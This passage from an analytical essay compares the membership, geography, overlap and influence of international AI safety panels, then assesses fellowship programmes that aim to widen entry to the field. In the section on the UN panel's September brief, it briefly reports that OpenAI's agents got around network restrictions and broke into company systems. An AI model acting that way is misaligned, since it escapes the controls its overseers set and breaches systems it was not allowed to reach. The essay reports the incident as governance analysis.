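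The EU is stricter than the UN about company ties. During their two-year term, experts on the EU panel may not work for a provider of AI systems or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Past jobs do not disqualify them, so Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, was eligible. The UN panel includes employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whom the EU would have had to reject. The EU panel therefore loses some inside knowledge, but it can recover part of it through public hearings, which the chair can arrange if three members ask.

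The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice. The 30 countries invited to the Bletchley summit each nominate one person to the report's Expert Advisory Panel, as do the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, describe the advisers' role as "technical feedback only"; the writers had full discretion over the text.

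Governments interpreted "expert" loosely. In the July 2025 members' list for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, Brazil, China and India had named AI professors, Japan a senior Sony executive, Türkiye the head of foreign relations at its industry ministry, and the United States a Department of Commerce lawyer. Of the 31 people on the list, 19 worked for governments, public agencies or international organisations, and only six for universities or research institutes. Two seats were still empty, including Australia's, which later went to Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page. The 2026 edition credits the same governments and organisations as the 2025 list, except for the United States.

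The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chooses the seven reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), but its control over what they assess may matter more. FLI selected the nine companies and 37 indicators and collected the evidence, and the reviewers then graded each company in six areas. One indicator is whether a company answered FLI's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that FLI had organised. A company that declined to endorse the statement because it thought it unwise would lose credit however the reviewers were chosen.

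### Where members and drafters work

Published lists allow a rough test of whether the Safety Report's drafters come from fewer places than its advisers. The 34 drafters are the chair, two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. The Report also has 24 senior advisers, mostly well-known academics, who comment on a full draft. The table places these people, and the members of the UN panel listed in *Panel Members*, by the location of the institution in their entry, or by its head office if the entry gives no location. It lists government-nominated advisers under the country that nominated them.

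| Region | UN members, by nationality | UN members, by workplace | Safety Report drafters | Senior advisers | Nominated advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Asia, with the Middle East | 12 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Europe | 12 | 11 | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| North America | 3 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 1 |
| Oceania | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unclear or international | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
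| Total | 40 | 40 | 34 | 24 | 32 |

Of the 31 drafters with a clear location, 30 work for organisations in Europe or North America. The exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. American and British organisations have 11 drafters each, together 71% of the 31.

A simple measure of a panel's concentration is the share of pairs of members who work in the same country. The 31 drafters form 465 pairs, of which 115 (25%) are in the same country. The 11 drafters in the United States account for 55 of these, the 11 in Britain for another 55, and those in Canada, France and Germany for five in total. The share is 19% for the senior advisers and 4% for the UN members. It is zero for the nominated advisers, because no country may have more than one.

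The drafters are therefore the most concentrated of these groups by country, but they are hardly concentrated by institution. Mila, Oxford, Stanford and the research group Forethought have two drafters each, and no institution has more. On the UN panel, Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each. The table assigns people to regions by their employer's head office, which can be misleading. It counts Jane Munga, a senior adviser who studies African technology policy for the Carnegie Endowment, as North American because her employer is in Washington.

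The groups also differ by sector. Of the drafters, 19 work for universities or research institutes, 12 for think tanks or specialist safety organisations, and one for a British research funding agency, while two are independent. None works for an AI company, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others reviewed a draft. The UN panel has 29 members from universities or research institutes and seven from companies.

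The UN's figures on nationality make its panel look more geographically dispersed than its members' workplaces are. Only two members are American, but at least seven work at American institutions, including people from Senegal, Iran, Latvia, Italy, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Of the eight African members, three work in Africa, one of them at Microsoft's laboratory in Kenya. Four work in Princeton, Zurich, Luxembourg and Halifax in Canada, and the eighth member's biography does not give a location. Many members who work abroad keep strong links with home. Tegawendé Bissyandé, the member in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

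The count for the cities in the usual complaint is as follows:

| Group | People | Berkeley | Toronto | Montreal | Share in the three cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Safety Report drafters | 34 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12% |
| Safety Report senior advisers | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8% |
| Safety Report nominated advisers, July 2025 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AI Safety Index reviewers | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 43% |

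The complaint fits only the AI Safety Index well, because of Stuart Russell in Berkeley and David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj in Montreal. No UN or Safety Report group in the table has more than one member from Berkeley or more than one from Toronto. If Forethought's two drafters are counted, Oxford has at least four of the Safety Report's drafters, as many as Berkeley, Toronto and Montreal combined.

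The table leaves out the EU panel, whose online list gives members' nationalities but not their employers. At least four of its 60 members come from Berkeley organisations: Hilton, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, and Michael Chen and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. Berkeley therefore has a larger share of the EU panel than of any of the UN or Safety Report groups, though only about 7%.

The table understates Montreal's role, because support staff also influence a report. Five members of the Safety Report's secretariat are from Mila, Bengio's institute, as is one of the chair's two special advisers. Another nine secretariat members are from Britain's AI Security Institute. Mila also said that several people from its community contributed to the UN panel's first report, alongside the panel's 40 members.

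### The same names on several panels

Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the Safety Report and sits on the EU panel. No one else on these lists belongs to three of the four bodies, but several belong to two. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Safety Report, is also on the UN panel, as are two of the Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany. Of the EU's 60 experts, four wrote or advised on the Safety Report, and six more reviewed parts of it informally. Russell and Yi Zeng, who is based in Beijing, grade companies for FLI and have advised on the Report.

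Of the 40 UN panel members, 36 have no listed role in the Safety Report, and neither do 50 of the 60 EU panel members, so the three bodies do not appear to draw on a single circle. The overlap is greatest in the most senior roles. If all three official bodies issued the same warning, a minister would not be getting three independent opinions, because Bengio helped to form each of them.

Panel members chose some of these leaders themselves. The UN panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs at their first meeting in March 2026. The EU panel's members put forward as their chair Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher who was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People from dozens of countries therefore chose well-known figures from narrow-sense AI safety. They may have trusted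 these figures' judgment or simply recognised their names, but in either case it would be odd to say that the hubs imposed them.

### Who decides what the reports cover

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second Safety Report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise in the most capable systems, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm as subjects. They reasoned that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including the new UN panel, could cover the broader concerns.

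The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven domains, including health and education, the economy, human rights, and culture and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI capabilities.

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, criticised this balance in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Virginia Dignum had served on the earlier UN advisory body that proposed the panel. They argue that the report prioritises frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They point out that these priorities match the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They object that outsiders cannot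 tell whether the panel ranked its topics by importance or by its members' interests, because it did not explain its ranking. They do not doubt those members' integrity.

The complaint about method is convincing, but it does not show that the panel's membership explains the report's emphasis on frontier risk. Most of the 40 members do not work on catastrophic risk. Their biographies mention children's rights, digital health, space radiation, language technology and the visual display of data. If the panel's make-up had directly determined the emphasis, the report would presumably have focused more on everyday uses and harms. Either a few prominent members had much more say than the rest, or a broad majority looked at the evidence and agreed that frontier risk should come first. A record of who drafted and amended each chapter would help to show which happened. Tucker and colleagues ask the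 panel to publish summaries of its meetings, its replies to expert comments and a method for handling minority views.

They also say that the report plays down disagreement. Forty experts from different disciplines should disagree about a lot, and the panel's mandate includes documenting that disagreement. Tucker and colleagues quote the report as noting that "no member endorses every point". The disclaimer in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) is weaker, describing a broad consensus and adding that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Such a disclaimer is normal for joint work, but readers cannot learn from it which points divided the members, or how evenly.

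A third objection is that the panel, according to Tucker and colleagues, relies heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety tests on their own systems. Appointing members of more nationalities would not solve this problem while so few laboratories outside the companies can test the most advanced models.

Published information about the panel answers part of the criticism but does not explain the order of the topics. Tucker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's text, as they do when they approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. In its disclaimer, the panel claims full discretion over the content, and in its FAQ, the UN rules out reviewing or approving the findings. The secretariat gives administrative and other support but does not direct the scientific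 work. Members must disclose their interests, but when Tucker and colleagues wrote, the UN had published no individual declarations. It had named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding.

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief examines an incident between May and July in which OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests, then broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. This choice of subject does not settle whether the panel's priorities are too narrow. The brief is again about frontier risk, but it responds to a real event that a panel meant to serve as an early-warning system could hardly have ignored. It also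 avoids estimating how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen.

The companies disclosed the incident after the July report came out, so it cannot have shaped the report's emphasis. But it suggests that the emphasis reflected more than the private interest of a few members. The EU panel also held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss-of-control incidents and self-improving AI systems. If the UN panel's next few briefs are also about frontier systems, the critics will have a stronger case.

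### Whether a seat brings influence

A nominated adviser to the Safety Report can comment on a draft, but the writers decide whether to act on the comment. The published procedures allow the Report to note dissenting views, so an adviser's objection may be recorded even if the writers reject it. A researcher would need the drafts, the comments and the writers' replies to find out whether advisers from Kenya or Indonesia changed anything. The climate panel publishes all of these for its reports. With these records, the researcher could count the comments from each country's adviser and the share that led to a change.

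When the UN was designing its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed giving advisers more power. An expert committee would draft the annual report. A separate advisory council could add dissenting footnotes, change the wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment, and approve the final text by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. The aim was to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Just over a third of the council's members could have blocked the report, so a government that disliked a finding would have had good reason to look for allies. The UN chose a single panel without such a council.

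A place on the UN panel carries more formal weight than one on the Safety Report's advisory panel, because the UN panel's members are responsible for the text of their report. But its 40 members, most of whom have full-time jobs elsewhere, had less than four months between their first meeting on 3 March and the publication of their report on seven domains on 1 July. With so little time, a few people with experience, staff and an existing draft are likely to do much of the writing, even if everyone behaves fairly. This favours members from well-funded institutes.

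The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, have equal rank but do not get equal attention. When the UN Security Council met in September 2026 to discuss existential risks from AI, Bengio was the only speaker from outside government and the AI industry, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. Apart from government representatives, nobody from civil society or the Global South spoke, and no women did. The article suggests that the Council could have added a woman by inviting Ressa. The panel followed its rules by electing one co-chair from a rich country and one from a poorer one, but other bodies decide whom to invite.

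A deeper objection is that a panel seat is of little use to a country without scientific capacity of its own. A member whose country has nobody able to test a frontier model can question a company's results but cannot produce rival ones. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that many countries lack the expertise and resources to assess AI systems or protect their citizens from them, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, warned that inequality will grow if a few wealthy regions keep the capacity to develop and govern AI. Guterres has proposed a global fund to build that capacity, WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports.

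The UN panel's brief relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a Berkeley evaluator with many ties to the leading companies. Experts from every region assessed the incident, but the main facts came from METR and the companies involved. A second team able to examine such incidents, in Nairobi, São Paulo or elsewhere, might improve the accuracy of the panel's findings more than several extra seats would.

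A lack of testing capacity in some countries is a reason to build that capacity while also giving out seats, rather than to withhold seats until it exists. Part of a Safety Report adviser's job is to share the findings at home, which a ministry official may do better than a professor. People affected by a panel's findings also have a claim to take part, even if they cannot run tests. However, broadening a panel's membership does not by itself broaden its evidence.

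It is also hard to show that the panels have much influence. On the day the September brief appeared, Guterres backed it and 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports. Finland and Norway had led the work on the declaration, which about a ninth of the UN's members adopted. Diplomats usually settle such texts in advance, so the brief probably did not lead to the declaration, though the panel's July report may have helped.

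The EU panel has a more direct route to influence. A majority of its members, 31 if all 60 seats are filled, can formally alert the Commission's AI Office to a risk from a general-purpose model. A rapporteur with the support of a third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information from a company. The Commission may refuse, but the members can use this defined power without an invitation. The Commission keeps control of routine work by appointing the rapporteur and contributors, in consultation with the chair.

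### Small panels and a division of work

Some panels have good reason to stay small and specialised. A few people who know the subject can meet often, read all the evidence and finish while it is still current. If members tend to make the same errors, a panel of 40 may be only slightly more reliable than a panel of seven. Even the EU's panel of 60 leaves most of the drafting to teams of about three.

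The AI Safety Index shows that a small panel can work quickly but gives each member a lot of influence. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the results in July. If a single reviewer changed all of a company's grades from B to F, its overall score would fall by 0.43 points, more than the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic in first place and OpenAI in second. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed or check whether Zeng, the only one based in Asia, graded the three Chinese companies differently from the other reviewers. Publishing the grades without names would show how much the reviewers disagreed and still give them some protection.

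Enlarging a panel does not make its judgement easier to check if it publishes only what every member can accept. Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress before 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, which covers nearly every possible outcome. They also include more specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Such forecasts could eventually show whether one type of panel judges better than another. No one has yet published such a comparison for any of the four bodies, and the case for their selection rules rests more on legitimacy and independence than on accuracy.

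The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) suggested dividing the work between the UN and a separate international body. The UN would produce broad reports over several years with governments deeply involved, as the climate panel does. This would give the findings political legitimacy and help officials build relationships with the experts. The separate body would have a much narrower focus, assessing the risks of advanced AI every year. Carnegie warned against a purely technical UN process led by scientists, because it might water down the content on AI risks and still fail to gain the legitimacy that comes from involving every government.

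The UN later created a panel close to the kind Carnegie had warned against. It is led by scientists, reports every year, and does not submit its text to governments. The feared dilution has not happened if Tucker and colleagues are right that frontier risk gets too much space. The loss of legitimacy is harder to judge because governments voted for the members by a wide margin, but approving a list of experts commits them to much less than approving a text.

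The Safety Report fits Carnegie's description of a narrow yearly assessment fairly well. Its writers dropped bias and privacy partly because the UN panel would cover them, but the panel's critics say it has covered such harms too thinly, which may leave a gap. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The two bodies could agree beforehand which subjects each will cover in depth, and the UN panel could publish its reasons for the order in which it covers them.

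## Programmes that try to widen entry

Panel organisers can choose only from people already in the field, and several programmes try to change who enters it. These programmes address different barriers, such as the cost of moving to a hub, a shortage of nearby mentors or difficulty getting a visa. Most of their published results are counts of participants who later found work in AI safety. These counts help assess the talent argument, but they provide almost no evidence on whether wider entry improves research or makes the field's advice more acceptable.

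### New hubs in other cities

A 2026 proposal would open hubs in more North American cities with many technology workers, such as Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. Each hub would be a shared office for new organisations, independent researchers, student groups and people who work remotely for employers elsewhere. Montreal is included even though it has Mila, apparently because the author checked cities for dedicated offices rather than for researchers.

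The plan would mainly help people in mid-career, including would-be founders, who often can't leave an established life to join a distant hub. Another argument for it is that more hubs would reduce groupthink, since the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities and debate them. This is weak evidence that more hubs would improve the field's judgment. Britain's largest safety employer is a government institute and the Bay Area has the leading companies, so the difference may come from who employs people rather than where they live.

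The author also gives four arguments against the plan, including that few people can set up a hub well and those who can have other valuable things to do. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, which may produce more such people, though its fellows train mainly in Berkeley and London.

Another difficulty is that an office needs people to fill it, but people may not take up the subject in a city without an office. One commenter thought a hub in Boston was long overdue but that Seattle should wait until it had more momentum. Organisers could begin with a weekly meeting and a few rented desks, and sign a lease once enough people used them. This would be slow but would avoid paying for an empty office.

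Hubs are also expensive, although the author thinks that AI safety in general is not short of money.

The last objection is that new hubs might draw people away from places where they would do better work. Suppose a large hub would raise a person's output by 26%, the generous estimate from the patent data, and a new hub has 20 members. Suppose also that members who would not have moved to a large hub would otherwise have done no safety research. The new hub then adds to total output unless 16 or more of its members would have moved, since 16 people producing 26% more would slightly exceed the output of 20. This leaves out the founders' time and the cost of the office, but it suggests that the lost output matters less than whether the hub attracts people who could not move.

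All seven suggested cities are in the United States or Canada, so the plan would not help an engineer in Lagos. It would also add little to the legitimacy of a field that the rest of the world already sees as North American.

### Remote programmes

Remote programmes let people take part without leaving home. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for three months. Participants need no research experience and work 5 to 20 hours a week, so they can keep a job or finish a degree. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, which SPAR called the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship so far.

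AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small project teams with a research mentor. The camp reports that one edition had 130 participants on 26 projects, ranging from interpretability to copyright litigation. Few programmes focused narrowly on AI safety would include litigation.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organisers, estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. At that rate, a camp with 130 participants would produce about 7 to 13. A preliminary estimate from the same work put the cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

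The evaluators tried to allow for people who would have become researchers anyway. They looked up the careers of 101 former participants instead of relying on whoever answered a survey. They picked out those who had done more safety research after the camp and judged whether each would have succeeded without it. This method is more careful than counting jobs, but it still depends on the evaluators' guesses about individuals. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclosed that Arb's directors had attended the camp.

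Remote participants may still have little say in what they study, as junior members of scattered teams often do.

### Local mentors: Cape Town compared with MATS

Groups in Cape Town, Nairobi, Buenos Aires, Singapore and Tokyo try to give people colleagues and advisers near home. In Cape Town, AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship for 10 people on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. About 1 in 100 applicants got a place, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

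MATS is the best-documented central programme to compare with it. Much of the detail on MATS applicants comes from unsigned analyses that read like internal working papers and sit on a separate website. One of them, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, covers the summer 2026 cohort.

| | MATS, summer 2026 | Cape Town fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mostly Berkeley, some in London | Cape Town |
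| Length | 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | 3 months |
| Fellows | 120 | 10 |
| Applicants | 2,203 | about 1,000, if 1 in 100 got a place |
| Share offered a place | 5.7% | about 1% |
| Mentors | 100, from AI companies, non-profits and Britain's AI Security Institute, among others | From Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto, MIT and others |
| Later careers | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field | First cohort finished in April |

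The Cape Town fellowship received about a thousand applications for ten places. This suggests that interest in the region does not limit the number of African researchers; places and mentors seem much scarcer. The fellowship rejected a larger share of its applicants than MATS did, but the two may have attracted very different applicants, so the rejection rates do not show which programme selects applicants better.

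The named mentors in Cape Town came from institutions in rich countries, including one in Toronto. The fellowship therefore let people take part without moving to a hub, but it still relied on the hubs' experts. Fellows may also pick up their mentors' assumptions, as climate authors trained abroad may have done. A programme like this becomes independent only when its former fellows can mentor new ones, which takes years.

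MATS's *Summer 2026* page strongly encourages fellows to take part in person, mainly because they learn from daily contact with one another. Mentors can accept remote fellows case by case, for example when family duties make travel difficult. In recent cohorts, about 80% of fellows who applied for an extension got one. Fellows can spend the extension in Berkeley, in London or at home, so someone might need to be in a hub for only three months of a year's research. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers remote places only to exceptional candidates.

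Applicants may not use language models to write their answers unless a form allows it. This rule makes cheating harder but may disadvantage people who write English as a second or third language.

MATS used a language model to grade the 2026 applications. In the main technical track, research skill made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%, according to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, another of the unsigned analyses. Fourteen applicants who had trained with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors many fellows, failed that stage, but mentors later ranked eight of them as suitable for a place. Most of those eight rankings came from Nanda's own selection process. He may have seen ability that the score did not capture, or favoured people he had already taught.

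Women made up 31% of MATS's 2026 applicants whose gender is recorded in *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, compared with 24% three cohorts earlier. In 2026 mentors judged 7.0% of the women and 8.3% of the men good enough for a place, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The change in MATS's applicants therefore reflects who applied more than how MATS selected them. The funnel analysis does not break applicants down by country, which is the information most needed to compare MATS with Cape Town.

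MATS's record of bringing people into the field looks impressive, but they mostly go to the field's existing centres. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that its fellows have produced over 215 publications in four years. In an earlier announcement, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR and Apollo Research, all five of which have their main offices in the Bay Area or London.

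When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 46% replied, and 78% of those were doing alignment work. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of those who didn't reply were doing such work. The survey also found three alumni working on making AI more capable, one of them on Anthropic's pre-training team.

In *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that a mentor had given them a reference (they could choose more than one answer). If these replies are typical, much of what newcomers gain is help getting hired despite employers' tendency to choose people they know. A regional programme would have to provide that help too, which is a good reason to use some mentors from the hubs.

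### A fellowship for Black researchers

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) runs a 12-week part-time fellowship, with four weeks of training followed by eight of research under a mentor. In its first funding appeal, BASE asked for $350,950 to pay three staff for six months and support 30 fellows, or about $11,700 per fellow. Within about two months of its launch, it had over 400 expressions of interest from possible fellows and more than 50 applications from mentors. Its reading group met twice a week, once at a time suited to North America and once at a time suited to West and East Africa.

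BASE uses all three arguments for wider membership in its appeal. It expects that without the fellowship many of its candidates would work on making AI more capable. It also argues that a worldwide treaty on AI safety would need experts from Africa and Latin America. Finally, it says that people on existing safety teams have similar backgrounds, which raises the risk of "correlated errors". It therefore wants the field to recruit able people whose errors are not correlated with theirs.

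The number of people who came forward supports the first argument, but only as evidence of interest. The third is an assumption, because nobody has measured whether the errors of Black safety researchers are less correlated with those of their colleagues. BASE also planned to train its fellows on much the same courses as everyone else, and aimed to place them in MATS, Astra and similar programmes. Both choices make sense for fellows who need jobs, but they would tend to make fellows think more like the people already in the field.

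BASE set targets for its pilot of at least 80% of fellows completing it, 70% finishing a project and publishing something about it, and 60% going on to a further programme, an internship or a job. Setting targets in advance keeps organisers from later choosing whichever measure turned out well.

One published result is *Whose Safety?*, the study of race in safety papers. Mírian Silva did most of it during a BASE fellowship while based in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. *Whose Safety?* also points out that most AI companies' safety frameworks set no threshold at which discrimination would require the company to act, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are partial exceptions. Few people in the field had asked this kind of question, which fits the idea that new members bring new subjects. But this is a single paper, and people who already cared about racial harm may have been more likely to apply. A larger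 test would compare the topics of fellows' papers with what they wrote before joining.

### Money and computing power

BASE also teaches ARENA, a technical curriculum that many newcomers to the field use. Research on AI models takes computing power as well as time. In *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, BASE asked for $50,000 to train 40 people, or $1,250 each, including $275 for computing and $220 for a stipend. MATS's winter 2027 fellows get a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing, plus housing, food and travel.

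The comparison is not quite fair, since a training exercise needs far less computing than an original experiment. But it does show that someone who has finished the BASE course would find it hard to produce work like a MATS fellow's without a further grant. The course's in-person sessions are planned for FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley, so people elsewhere could attend only the online part.

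BASE had raised about $15,000 in the year before that request. Two-thirds of it came from Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and sits on BASE's advisory board. AI Safety Camp's organisers at one point needed another $21,000 to run even a minimal edition, and warned that the programme would probably end without it. The programme later ran again. These cases count against the view that AI safety has plenty of money. Funders may have enough for established organisations but little for programmes that bring in outsiders. They may also have decided that the money would do more elsewhere, which is harder to judge without results that both sides trust.

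Governments could help widen entry. Britain's AI Security Institute already gives grants, and the global fund that Guterres has proposed would target countries with few experts of their own. Public money would also give researchers an alternative to the field's dominant philanthropic funder. National institutes can offer steady jobs, unlike three-month fellowships.

### Visas

MATS arranges and pays for J-1 visas, which admit people to the United States for exchange programmes. If fellows cannot get a J-1, it expects to place most of them in its London office, but it does not help with British visas, so any who need one must get it themselves. Fellows in Berkeley on a J-1 must take part full-time, so they cannot keep a part-time job or care for someone during the day.

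Staying on is harder, because most foreign researchers who take a job in the United States need an H-1B visa, for which the employer must apply. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. A large AI company could afford that for someone it badly wanted, but for a small non-profit it could be as much as the researcher's salary. Such a fee therefore favours large companies over independent evaluators, and Americans over foreigners.

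Some J-1 visitors must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B. A researcher may lose a job offer because of this rule, but it could help the field spread, since people who train in Berkeley and then have to go home are the most likely founders of a hub in Nairobi or São Paulo. A funder could offer them a salary for those two years, which would cost much less than opening an office before anyone had agreed to use it.

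### How a success rate can mislead

Suppose a programme admits 20 people, each from a different country. Twelve had already decided to work on AI safety and would have found jobs in it anyway. Three others enter the field because of the programme, and the remaining five leave it. A year later, 15 of the 20 work in AI safety, so the organisers can truthfully report a success rate of 75%, even though only three people, or 15% of the cohort, work in the field because of the programme.

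A survey can raise the figure further. If 10 of the 15 people who stayed reply, but only one of the five who left does, 91% of respondents will be working in the field.

MATS's published rate is also 75%, and nobody can tell from it whether the programme changed the careers of most of its fellows or very few. Its selection makes this even harder to judge, because a programme that picks the most able and committed 6% of its applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing.

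Now suppose that all 15 successful fellows move to Berkeley. The field gains people from 15 countries, so the programme has widened who takes part, but no other city has gained a researcher. If the field had 100 people before, 40 of them in Berkeley, Berkeley's share rises from 40% to 48%.

By the talent argument, an able engineer's move abroad is a success. It might also improve the field's judgment, if newcomers keep their different habits of thought. But it is a loss for a country that wants its own people to test AI models.

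Organisers can correct some of these errors with little effort. The organisers of one online alignment course checked what participants had done beforehand and estimated that 18 of the 342 people they admitted (5%) already worked on AI safety. Without that check, they would have counted those 18 as successes. Programmes also share participants. One researcher examined the profiles of about 650 current and former fellows of nine programmes and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. If every programme counts these people as its own successes, the combined total will exceed the number of people who entered the field.

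### What a fair trial would record

The best comparison is between people who narrowly got into a programme and people who narrowly missed. The two groups should be almost equally able and keen, so a later difference between them is probably due to the programme.

MATS already has most of what it would need to estimate the effect of joining the programme by comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off, but it would have to choose the right cut-off. The score that decides who reaches the final stage would be a poor choice, because people just above its cut-off rarely get a place. In 2026, mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had passed it in the normal way. Comparing people on either side would therefore show the effect of having an application read, not of joining MATS. MATS also let more than 100 people through by other routes, so the score did not fully determine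 who reached the final stage.

A better cutoff to study is the one between offers and the waiting list. In 2026, 126 people received offers and 63 went on the waiting list. Each mentor or group of mentors ranks its applicants, so MATS could compare the last people each admitted with the first people each left out. It should not compare everyone admitted with everyone on the list, because the highest-ranked fellows would have done well anywhere.

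One cohort would be too small. Suppose there are 63 people just above the line and 63 just below it, and 75% of the first group and 60% of the second later work in AI safety. That difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could be due to chance. Four cohorts of that size would halve the margin to about 8 points, and MATS now runs three cohorts a year.

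An even better method would be for mentors to admit their clear favourites as usual, then fill the last few places by lottery from applicants they find hard to rank. Organisers lose little by leaving a place to luck if they can't tell two candidates apart, though they may dislike doing so.

Researchers should record where people in both groups lived and worked before applying and where they are two or three years later, using public profiles as well as surveys. They should also record who joined other programmes, because many people who narrowly miss one fellowship join another, which makes the first look less useful than it is. To find out whether the work improved, reviewers who don't know who got a place could assess each person's best paper and whether its author chose the question.

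To test the judgment argument, programmes could also ask people to forecast events due within a year or two, both when they apply and after they finish. If remote or regional fellows made different errors from Berkeley fellows at the start but the same errors at the end, training would be removing the variety that wider entry was meant to bring.

Cape Town's 10 fellows are too few for any of these comparisons on their own. Small programmes would need to agree on questions and definitions and pool their results over several years, including results for the applicants they turned down.
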